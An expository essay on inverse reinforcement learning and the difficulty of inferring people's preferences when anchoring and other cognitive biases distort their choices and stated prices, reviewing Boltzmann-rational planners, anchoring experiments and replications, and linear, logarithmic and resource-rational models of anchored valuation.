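# Anchoring and other cognitive biases in inverse reinforcement learning

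## Rewards, planners and the inference of preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that develops methods for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. IRL reverses this by inferring the reward from the behaviour. When the agent is a person, the reward represents whatever that person values, and the task resembles what economists call revealed preference.

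People's preferences are harder to infer from their behaviour because they do not always act in the way that best serves their values. Their errors are often systematic, and psychologists call these systematic errors cognitive biases. In anchoring, for example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number tend to value an item at a price closer to that number. An observer who takes the price at face value will mistake the number's influence for part of the person's preference. Whether the observer can separate the two effects depends on what they assume about how values lead to behaviour.

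Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can use any reward function that produces good driving, even an incorrect one. Biases cause trouble when the goal is to learn what a person actually prefers, because the reward function then has to be correct.

### States, actions and rewards

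Suppose Maya leaves work hungry and comes to a street corner, where she can go into a donut shop or walk on to a café that serves a better meal. Her situation can be modelled as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations she can be in (at the corner, in the donut shop, in the café), and its *actions* are the things she can do in each. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given her current state and action. For simplicity, both of her actions lead with certainty to the place she is heading for. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each state and action to represent what she values. Here the reward is 6 for the donut, 0 for the walk and 10 for the café meal.

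Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, the donut is worth 6 to Maya at the corner, and walking on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. These totals are Q-values: Q(s, a) is the discounted reward she can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A *policy*, π, is the rule that says what she does in each state, either as one action or as a set of probabilities. Maya's best policy is to walk on. (With γ = 0.5 the café would be worth only 5 to her at the corner and she should take the donut, so even here the right action depends on more than R.)

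### From behaviour back to reward

An observer sees the states and actions but not R. Suppose Maya turns into the donut shop, and the observer is weighing two reward functions. One puts the café meal at 10. The other puts it at 4, which makes walking on worth 3.6, well short of the donut's 6. Bayes' rule combines what the observer believed beforehand with what Maya did:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R)

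If the two reward functions start out equally probable, their relative probability after we observe the behaviour depends only on the likelihood, P(behaviour | R). Here, that is the probability that somebody with reward function R chooses a donut.

A reward function ranks outcomes but does not specify how well a person pursues them. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, make this gap explicit by formulating IRL as a Bayesian problem. They need a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a distribution over the policies a person with those rewards might follow. The transition probabilities cancel out of their formula, so the actions inform the observer about the reward function only through the assumed link between reward and policy.

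Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call that link the *planner*. A planner, p, is a function from reward functions to policies, and it contains all of a person's rationality and all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) with p(R) = π is a *decomposition* of the policy π, meaning that it reproduces exactly what the person does. In this notation the likelihood is a sum over planners,

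P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it is undefined until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner.

What the observer learns from Maya's donut depends on the planner the observer assumes. If she plans optimally, only the reward function with the poor café can explain her choice, so the observer is certain of it after one observation. A greedy planner picks the option with the largest immediate reward. If Maya is greedy, she compares 6 with 0 and takes the donut under either reward function, so the observer's odds stay at fifty-fifty. The greedy planner with the good café and the optimal planner with the poor one are both decompositions of the policy "take the donut", and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy has rival decompositions like these.

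### The optimal planner and the Boltzmann planner

The optimal planner returns the action with the highest Q-value in each state. As a model of people it is brittle. One donut rules out the good café for ever, and real people vary their choices from day to day for no visible reason. Most work therefore softens it into *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

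P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all available actions a′.

The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the person favours the option with the higher Q. With two options, only the difference in Q matters. For Maya, walking on has a Q that is 3 higher than the donut's, so she walks on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3β)). This probability is 50% at β = 0, 82% at β = 0.5, 95% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2. As β grows without limit, her behaviour approaches that of the optimal planner. An observer who assumes β = 1 and sees her choose the donut once puts the probability of the poor café at about 95%.

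β has no scale of its own. Double every reward, halve β, and all the probabilities stay as they were. For this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating β takes a reward function the researcher already knows, for calibration. The same survey gives the special case that matters most for training language models on people's comparisons of two outputs: set β to 1, restrict the choice to a pair, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods of this kind treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

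*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann distribution from satisficing, the habit of settling for good enough. The derivation fixes how far a person's expected reward falls short of the best available and otherwise assumes as little as possible about their choices (formally, it maximises their entropy). A larger shortfall gives a smaller β. Economists reach the same formula from discrete-choice models, in which a person always picks the option with the highest value, including a momentary bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see. If these hidden shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the observed choices follow a Boltzmann distribution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and maximum-entropy IRL produce identical behaviour from identical rewards, so they cannot be distinguished using records of states and actions.

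I think that equivalence matters here more than its technical dress suggests.

If Maya takes the donut one day, the formula can be read to mean that she made a mistake or, as economists read it, that she really wanted a donut that day. The formula therefore leaves open whether a choice reflects an error or a preference, even without any bias.

Much of this mathematics predates machine learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the history. Kalman recovered the objectives of simple control systems in 1964, McFadden published the economists' model of one-off choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000. Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form with a Boltzmann likelihood in 2007, and from 2008 Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy version and tested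 it on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

### Noise and bias

A Boltzmann chooser makes mistakes, but it is always more likely to take the better action, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Over enough choices, the evidence from the better actions outweighs the evidence from the mistakes. If Maya likes the café and has β = 1, she takes the donut on about five days in a hundred. Each donut day multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward function by about 19, but each of the other ninety-five or so days multiplies the odds in favour of the right one by about 11.

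If she instead has the greedy planner and likes the café just as much, she takes the donut every day. An observer who still assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward function by 19 each day. The observer's answer therefore gets worse with more data, and after five days the odds are about 2.7 million to one.

Unlike noise, a *bias* is a systematic departure from the behaviour that would best serve a person's reward function. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about their values.

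Letting the observer infer the noise level along with the reward does not always solve the problem, as an example from Steinhardt and Evans shows. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper, cares about finishing it, and puts it off until the last possible day. They ran Bayesian inference under a model in which Alice is optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had relaxed for six days, the model gave a very high probability that the finished paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work on the last day, the estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could now explain her behaviour only as very noisy. A model that also allowed Alice to overweight the present never gave a high probability that she did not care.

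If a model allows for biased planners, the option a person picks most often may not be the one it infers they prefer. Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which an agent chose a donut chain twice and a vegetarian café once. When the model allowed for temptation, it put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. Without that allowance, it favoured the donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. The 0.59 is only slightly above even, and it depends on the prior, rising as high noise is given a lower prior probability.

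### Stated prices

A choice between two meals shows which one a person ranked higher, and prices can show by how much, at least in principle. The anchoring problem is mostly about prices. A person's *willingness to pay* for a good is the most they would give up to have it. We call this amount, if it exists, the underlying value, v, and the amount the person names the stated price, y.

Simply asking people what they would pay for a good works badly. *Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research* (Lusk, Alexander and Rousu, 2004) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about three when no real money was involved. The usual remedy is a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). The person states a price y, and the experimenter then draws a price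 x at random. If x is at or below y, the person buys the good and pays x. Otherwise, there is no sale.

The stated price determines whether a sale happens but not what the buyer pays, so buyers do best to state what the item is worth to them, whatever price is drawn. Suppose a mug is worth $6 to Maya. If she states $8, this changes the outcome only when the drawn price is between $6 and $8, and she then pays, say, $7 for a mug worth $6. If she states $4, this changes the outcome only when the drawn price is between $4 and $6, and she then misses the chance to buy the mug for, say, $5.

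A short calculation gives the same result. If the price x is spread evenly between $0 and $10, her expected gain from stating y is the integral of (v − x)/10 from 0 to y, which is (vy − y²/2)/10. Its slope is (v − y)/10, positive below v and negative above it, so her expected gain is highest at y = v. Stating y instead of v costs her (y − v)²/20 on average. An error of $2 in either direction costs 20 cents, and Lusk and colleagues found the same 20-cent loss in their simulations whether the good was worth $2, $5 or $8. An error of 50 cents costs 1.25 cents.

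So people do best by stating their true value, but the incentive to do so is rather weak. Lusk and colleagues tested whether the size of the penalty matters by assigning 20 students known values for a fictitious good. Students with high values made errors more than two and a half times as large under this procedure as in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which penalises errors by high-value bidders more heavily. The sample is small and not all of their predictions held up, but the result is consistent with weaker penalties leading to larger errors. People also may not work out what a good is worth to them before answering. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the procedure can fall short when learning about the good is costly.

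The argument for honesty also assumes that the worth of the mug does not depend on which prices might have come up. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (named by its three inventors' initials) reports growing experimental evidence that stated prices do shift with the distribution of the random price. A person with a fixed v and an optimal planner would never change their stated price in this way. Either the procedure changes what people want as they take part, or they are not answering optimally, and we cannot tell which from the prices alone.

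Naming a price is an action whose Q-value is the expected gain. An observer who assumes the optimal planner can take the stated price as v. Under the Boltzmann planner, with the same even spread of prices and v well inside the range, the stated prices form a bell curve centred on v with variance 10/β, so the average of many answers converges to v. An anchor pulls the answers, and therefore their average, towards itself. Collecting more answers under the same anchor makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

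## How far irrelevant numbers move stated prices

The best-known demonstration of anchoring involved a factual estimate rather than a price. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

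In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the strength of this pull. One group, the calibration group, estimates a quantity without seeing an anchor. Other people first compare the quantity with an anchor, which the researchers set at either the 15th or the 85th percentile of the calibration group's estimates. The *anchoring index* is then

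(median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their answers move one for one with it. For the length of the Mississippi, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, report anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles and median answers of 300 and 1,500 miles. The index is 1,200 / 1,930, or 0.62.

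Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the anchor and the number the person would have given without it. The index estimates the anchor's weight in that average, called the *anchoring weight*, w. When the anchors take many values instead of two, the slope of a regression of answers on anchors also estimates w.

Anchoring on facts and anchoring on valuations need separate treatment. A researcher can check how far each group's estimates of the Mississippi's length are from the true figure, but nobody can look up what a bottle of wine is worth to Maya. An experiment can show that two randomly formed groups, who should value the wine equally on average, state different prices, but not which group's prices are closer to its underlying values, or whether such values exist. A proposed price may also carry real information about a good, whereas a number on a wheel carries none about the United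 Nations.

### Social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested anchoring on goods that people could buy. They showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning their prices. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar amount and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and the stated price went through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, so students had a reason to answer honestly. Nobody could buy more than one product.

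The table gives the average stated price for each fifth of the students, ordered by their two digits, and the correlation between digits and prices.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $11.82 | $13.45 | $21.18 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $26.82 | $29.27 | $34.55 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
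| Average wine | $8.64 | $14.45 | $12.55 | $15.45 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $22.45 | $18.09 | $24.55 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $16.18 | $15.82 | $19.27 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $10.64 | $12.45 | $13.27 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as students in the lowest fifth. All six correlations are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because the sample had only 55 people. For a correlation of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.55. The six results are also not independent, because the same students priced all six products using the same digits.

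### Orderly prices at an arbitrary level

Although the anchor moved the students' prices, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that people's relative prices are sensible but the overall level depends on the anchor. They suggest that a person's first decision becomes a precedent for later ones.

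Most of their further experiments used an unpleasant sound, which has no market price and which participants could sample before valuing it. In one, 132 people at MIT heard the sound for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered the same question for 50 cents, and a control group saw no figure. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths, which economists call their *willingness to accept*. The average was 39.8 cents after the 10-cent anchor, 59.6 cents after the 50-cent anchor and 43.9 cents with no anchor.

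People in every group asked for more money to hear longer sounds. Averaged over the groups, they asked for 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute, and the ratios between these prices did not depend on the anchor. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and listening. An observer who saw only the high-anchor group would see steady, reasonable behaviour and could easily mistake the whole price schedule for the group's preferences.

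Raising the stakes did not remove the effect. When the sounds lasted ten times as long and the payments were ten times as large, people with social security digits above the median asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for the rest. People's earlier prices also affected their later ones. Those who priced the 600-second sound first asked for $5.16, while those who priced two shorter sounds before it asked for $7.15.

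Competing in an auction did not remove the anchor's influence either. Groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to be paid for listening to the sound, and the three lowest bidders heard it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids drew closer together within each group but not between groups with different anchors.

Participants might have treated the anchors as hints about what the sound was worth. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 44 people, three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, and anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen all three anchors, so the order would not have mattered if people had simply pooled them as evidence. But those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63.1 cents, while those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45.3 cents, even though the 10-cent starters had just seen the 90-cent anchor.

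The anchors had less influence on comparisons with other experiences. After the high-stakes experiment, participants ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the ranking had no detectable relation to their anchor. The 44 people in the later experiment also chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72% chose the sound, compared with 64% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

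Evidence is mixed on whether preference inference can avoid anchoring by using comparisons. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that anchoring in numeric judgements vanished in two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two alternatives. But anchoring persisted in one of the 2003 experiments, where participants chose, line by line, between a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar and various durations of the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would tolerate up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. The higher anchor nearly doubled the average even though every answer was a choice between two options. Comparisons may be less prone to anchoring when the anchored quantity, here the duration of the sound, stays the same across them.

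### Replications with weaker effects

Later experiments on valuations have found effects ranging from large to none. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports the cleanest null result. Each of the 316 participants received a bottle of wine that cost €6.00 or €7.50 in shops, then rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They decided whether to sell the bottle for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. The decisions involved real money, and the die rolls made it obvious that the anchor was random.

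Participants with high anchors asked for €6.07 on average, and those with low anchors asked for €5.79. The regression slope, which estimates w, was 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. Even the upper end of that interval is far below the w of roughly 0.5 from the sound experiment, where raising the anchor by 40 cents raised the average price by about 20 cents.

Two other studies had already cast doubt on the 2003 results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis published several null results in 2012, and Maniadis, Tufano and List found a modest difference in 2014. The next table uses figures that Ioannidis and colleagues collected. *Hedges' g* is the difference between the groups' average prices divided by their pooled standard deviation. The table gives its absolute value, and a price ratio below 1 means the high-anchor group stated lower prices.

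| Study | Good | People | High-anchor price / low-anchor price | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Familiar products | 55 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Ariely and colleagues | Sound, social security anchor | 90 | 1.62 | 1.14 |
| Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis | Familiar, buying price | 78 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis | Unfamiliar, selling price | 108 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
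| Maniadis, Tufano and List | Unfamiliar, selling price | 116 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Familiar, buying price | 117 (average of three results) | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine, selling price | 316 | 1.05 | 0.09 |

Given the sample size, the 2014 estimate has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so it is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. Yoon and colleagues combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that anchoring of willingness to pay is generally robust and that differences in procedure do not explain the conflicting results.

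### Why the results differ

Ioannidis and colleagues disagree about procedure. They compared 19 studies with real incentives and sorted them by whether participants could have believed that the anchor was informative. Studies with transparently random anchors showed no effect, and the remaining studies showed a sizeable one. They put studies using social security numbers in a doubtful middle category, because about a third of participants in a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson said they had thought the number was informative. They also put the experiments of Yoon and colleagues in this category, because those participants knew that the price was random but not how it was generated.

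On this view, people misjudge which numbers carry information, and their prices then respond to what they believe. Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, describe how someone unsure what a product is worth may take a proposed price as an approximation of its value or as a sign of its quality. The wine experiment fits this account. After stating their prices, participants traded with one another and then priced the bottle again. Although they had ignored the die, their new prices were about 34 cents higher for each extra euro in the prices they had seen other traders bid, ask or accept.

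The account does not easily explain, however, why the first of three anchors outweighed the most recent one in the sound experiment. The evidence so far that an obviously random number moves a price with real money at stake is poor, but only the 2012 paper and the die experiment used transparently random anchors, so a few good studies could change that conclusion.

The broadest evidence is Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 effect sizes from many kinds of judgement. They find an average effect size (g) of 0.825 for high against low anchors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. The effect remains large after they account for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones. But they find smaller or null effects when the anchor is a random number or is in a different unit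 from the answer. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular price.

Across the published literature, anchoring is weaker in studies that pay participants for accuracy. However, the preprint version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a pre-registered study of 1,968 people in which incentives did not weaken anchoring. I would give this study more weight because it was designed to compare the conditions directly. Published studies that pay for accuracy probably differ from the rest in other ways too, such as how clearly they explain the anchor.

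Familiarity with the good seems to matter only when people could take the anchor as information about its value. In studies with such anchors, Ioannidis and colleagues find stronger anchoring for unfamiliar goods, such as unpleasant sounds, than for wine or chocolate. Anchors move buying and selling prices about equally. Small samples may account for some of the largest effects. In the same collection, two studies with 46 and 48 participants have a g of 1.77 and 3.23, respectively, whereas a study of suggested payments in pay-what-you-want sales, averaging 1,383 people per result, has a g of 0.14. Selective publication would produce this pattern, although the studies also differ in design.

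### Variation between goods and between people

A planner model needs to predict how many dollars a price moves, and a standardised effect size alone can't show that. When people's answers vary little, even a modest shift produces a very large standardised effect. The essay *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that a replication of anchoring on facts found a smaller difference in means than the original but a larger standardised effect. The same happens with prices. In the collection by Ioannidis and colleagues, one set of results from 2006 has high-anchor prices 36% above low-anchor prices and a g of 2.9, while another from the same paper has them 295% higher and a g of only 1.0.

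The 2003 product prices allow a rough estimate of w for each good. If the two-digit numbers were evenly spread, the average anchors of the highest and lowest fifths were about $80 apart. Dividing the price differences by $80 gives a w of 0.14 for the chocolates, about 0.2 for the book, the trackball and the average wine, 0.32 for the rare wine and 0.49 for the keyboard. The largest estimate is 3.5 times the smallest, but much of that spread reflects how expensive the goods are. Each extra dollar on the anchor raised the stated price by between 1.0% and 1.5% of the good's average price.

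The anchor thus seems to have scaled prices up or down more than it added a fixed amount to them. The auction for unpleasant sounds suggests the same. Raising the anchor from 10 cents to $1 added 23 cents to bids for the 10-second sound, 94 cents for the 30-second sound and 144 cents for the 60-second sound. If a single w applied to every sound, the increase would have been the same for all three.

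In the first sound experiment, people given a 50-cent anchor asked for 59.6 cents on average, while people without an anchor asked for 43.9 cents. A weighted average of 43.9 and 50 can't exceed 50, so a model that pulls each price part of the way towards the anchor would predict an increase, but too small a one.

Less is known about differences between people. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, asked participants outside the usual student pool what they would charge for a work task. Anchors moved wage demands significantly more among people with less education and less work experience, and these two factors accounted for the differences between men and women. A single w for a whole population would therefore misjudge some groups more than others, and here the error would fall on people whose wages are probably already low.

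Measuring w for one person is harder still, because a standard experiment shows each participant only one anchor. It reveals the average effect but not how the effect varies from person to person. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (Mikhaeil and Green, 2026), which reanalyses an anchoring experiment among others, notes that researchers never observe the same person's response both with and without a treatment. The average shift is $2 whether everyone shifts by $2 or half the people shift by $4 and the rest not at all. The spread of prices within each group can narrow the possibilities but usually cannot determine how much the effect varies.

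When one person prices the same good under two anchors, the first price affects the second, as the sound experiments showed. Using a different good for each question reduces this problem but requires a model that separates the person's susceptibility to anchors from the goods' values. Turner and Schley developed one version of their Anchor Integration Model to measure individual differences in susceptibility and another to measure differences between groups, and fitted both to data from two experiments. The few studies that have checked the reliability of anchoring tasks found it to be low, so a person's susceptibility on one set of questions only weakly predicts their susceptibility on the next.

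## Formal models of an anchored valuer

To use this evidence in inference, an observer needs a planner, in this case a rule that takes what a good is worth to someone and the number they have just seen, and returns the price they will state. The simplest candidate is the weighted average that defines the anchoring weight:

y = (1 − w)v + wa

Suppose a second-hand paperback is worth £2 to Maya and her anchoring weight is 0.3. After an anchor of £0, she states a value of 0.7 × £2 + 0.3 × £0 = £1.40, and after an anchor of £10, she states £4.40. Her reward function is the same both times, so the £3 difference comes entirely from the planner.

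### Linear and logarithmic versions

An observer who knows both w and the anchor can recover v using v = (y − wa)/(1 − w). A price of £4.40 after a £10 anchor then gives Maya's value of £2. The result is sensitive to w, though. An observer who took w to be 0.2 would infer that the book is worth £3 to Maya, and one who took it to be 0.4 would infer 67p.

Rearranging the formula gives y − a = (1 − w)(v − a). As long as w is below 1, the stated price is above the anchor exactly when the underlying value is. So if someone asks Maya whether she would pay £10 for the book, the £10 distorts only the price she names afterwards, not her yes-or-no answer.

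Real answers to yes-or-no questions do not fit the weighted average neatly. Hofstetter and colleagues asked 279 students at a Swiss university whether they would buy a gym bag at one randomly chosen price. Compared with prices from the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, the answers implied less demand at low prices and more at high ones. The researchers model this with the same weighted average but give each person a separate weight. They assume that the weights average zero, so some people's valuations move away from the price they are shown. Under the formula, only a weight above 1 can turn a no into a yes. Plain noise would produce the same pattern, because people who answer at random accept high and low prices equally often.

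The logarithmic version averages the logarithms of the value and the anchor:

log y = (1 − w) log v + w log a, or equivalently y = v^(1 − w) × a^w

With v = £2 and w = 0.3, an anchor of £10 now gives a stated price of £3.24. The two models differ more when the anchor is extreme. After an anchor of £100, Maya states £6.47 under the logarithmic model and £31.40 under the linear one. Doubling the anchor in the logarithmic model raises her price by 23% whatever the good is worth to her, whereas each extra pound on the anchor adds 30p in the linear model.

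The logarithmic version is more plausible when anchors or values span a wide range and when people judge prices in proportions, as the product and sound experiments suggest they do. It fails when the anchor is zero, because it then predicts a price of zero for every item. The two versions are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of prices, and the linear one is easier to work with.

Estimates of the Mississippi's length show how much the choice of model can matter. Hatcher (2014), in *A Sticky Space Model for Explanation and Individuation of Anchoring Effects*, compares the familiar results with a later experiment by Mussweiler and Strack that used an anchor of 30,000 miles. The median estimate without an anchor was 800 miles. If we take that as v, we can calculate w for each result under each model.

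| Anchor (miles) | Median estimate (miles) | w, linear model | w, logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 300 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 30,000 | 3,768 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The linear weight varies almost sevenfold, whereas the logarithmic weight varies by a factor of 1.7, although the last row comes from different participants. An observer who fitted the linear model to the first two anchors would predict an estimate of about 19,000 miles for the third.

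Both versions place every answer between the value and the anchor, but the average price in the first sound experiment fell outside that range. Individual answers sometimes do too. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test in which people estimated a quantity, saw an anchor and then estimated the quantity again. Dividing the change in their estimate by the distance from the first estimate to the anchor gives a weight w for each question. About one in eight of these weights fell below 0 or above 1, and the researchers discarded them.

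### Adjustment that stops too early

The weighted average describes the result of anchoring but not how it happens. Tversky and Kahneman explained it as *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. In a later version by Epley and Gilovich, people move in steps and stop at the first number they find plausible. A low anchor then leaves the estimate at the lower end of a person's plausible range, as *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) explains.

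Suppose Maya finds any price from £1 to £3 plausible for the paperback, and she adjusts from the anchor in small steps until she reaches that range. She stops at £1 after a £0 anchor and at £3 after an anchor of either £10 or £100. If the anchor is already in the range, she repeats it. This process therefore does not produce a weighted average.

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* expresses adjustment as a function of time. A person moves a fixed distance away from the anchor, pauses, and moves again until the steps run out. The total adjustment after t seconds is the step size times the number of steps completed. If Maya starts at an anchor of £10 and moves down £1 every two seconds, she reaches £7 after six seconds and £4 after twelve. Giving people less time should therefore leave them closer to the anchor.

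Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time in any of them. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor of either half or twice the true length. Half of the group had a limit of about two minutes for the whole task. High anchors produced estimates averaging 1,567 km longer than low ones, but the gap was not significantly larger under the time limit. People with the limit finished in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried, so the test may be weaker than it looks. People may also make all their adjustments within a second or two, in which case a limit of minutes would not interrupt them.

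### Stopping when more thought is not worth it

A *resource-rational* model assumes that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, first applied the idea to anchoring, and Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, developed it into a fuller theory. They represent what a person knows about a quantity as a probability distribution over its possible values. The person answers by drawing a value from that distribution but cannot do so directly, and instead approaches it through a random walk known as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

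1. Start with the anchor as the current estimate.
2. Propose a random change, with increases and decreases equally likely.
3. If the proposed value is more probable than the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. After a set number of steps, report the current estimate.

Suppose Maya's beliefs about the paperback's worth form a bell curve centred on £2 with a standard deviation of £1, and her current estimate is £4. She always accepts a proposed move to £3 but accepts a move to £5 only about 8% of the time. Her estimates drift towards £2 and then vary around it, and after enough steps the starting point no longer affects them.

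Each step takes time, however. The model assumes that people choose the number of steps, t, that minimises

expected cost of error + γt,

where γ is the cost of one step. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The average error left over from the anchor shrinks by at least a constant factor, r, with every step. If it shrinks by exactly that factor, the average answer is

r^t × a + (1 − r^t) × v,

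which is the linear model with w = r^t. The anchoring weight is then the fraction of the initial error that remains when the person stops thinking.

Each step brings Maya's answer closer to £2 on average, but eventually the improvement is worth less than the effort. As a simplified example, suppose that r = 0.8, Maya starts at £10, and we ignore the random scatter of her answers. Her initial error is £8, and the first step removes £1.60 of it. The sixth step removes 52p and the seventh would remove 42p. If the effort of a step is equivalent to 50p of error, she stops after six steps with w = 0.26 and states £4.10. If it is equivalent to 10p, she takes thirteen steps and states £2.44.

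Whether w stays constant depends on when she chooses the number of steps. If she chose it afresh for an anchor of £100, and each step cost 50p, she would take seventeen steps and state £4.21, hardly more than after the £10 anchor. In the published model, people instead settle on a number of steps that works well on average across the problems they usually face. This keeps w the same for near and far anchors, although the Mississippi estimates seem to fit better with people taking more steps when the anchor is absurd.

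The theory predicts that w should rise with the penalty for taking time and fall with the penalty for error. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) by having people predict when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable, ten past departures and the time the commuter reached the stop. Participants started each prediction with 100 points, which became a small cash bonus. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others they faced both penalties or neither.

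The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and supplied no anchor, so the researchers inferred participants' starting points from the pattern of their errors. In the second, 43 participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. The table shows w from the linear model, which is the share of the distance between the inferred starting point and the true departure time that participants failed to cover.

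| Penalties | w, no anchor supplied | w, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Errors only | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Time only | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.68 |

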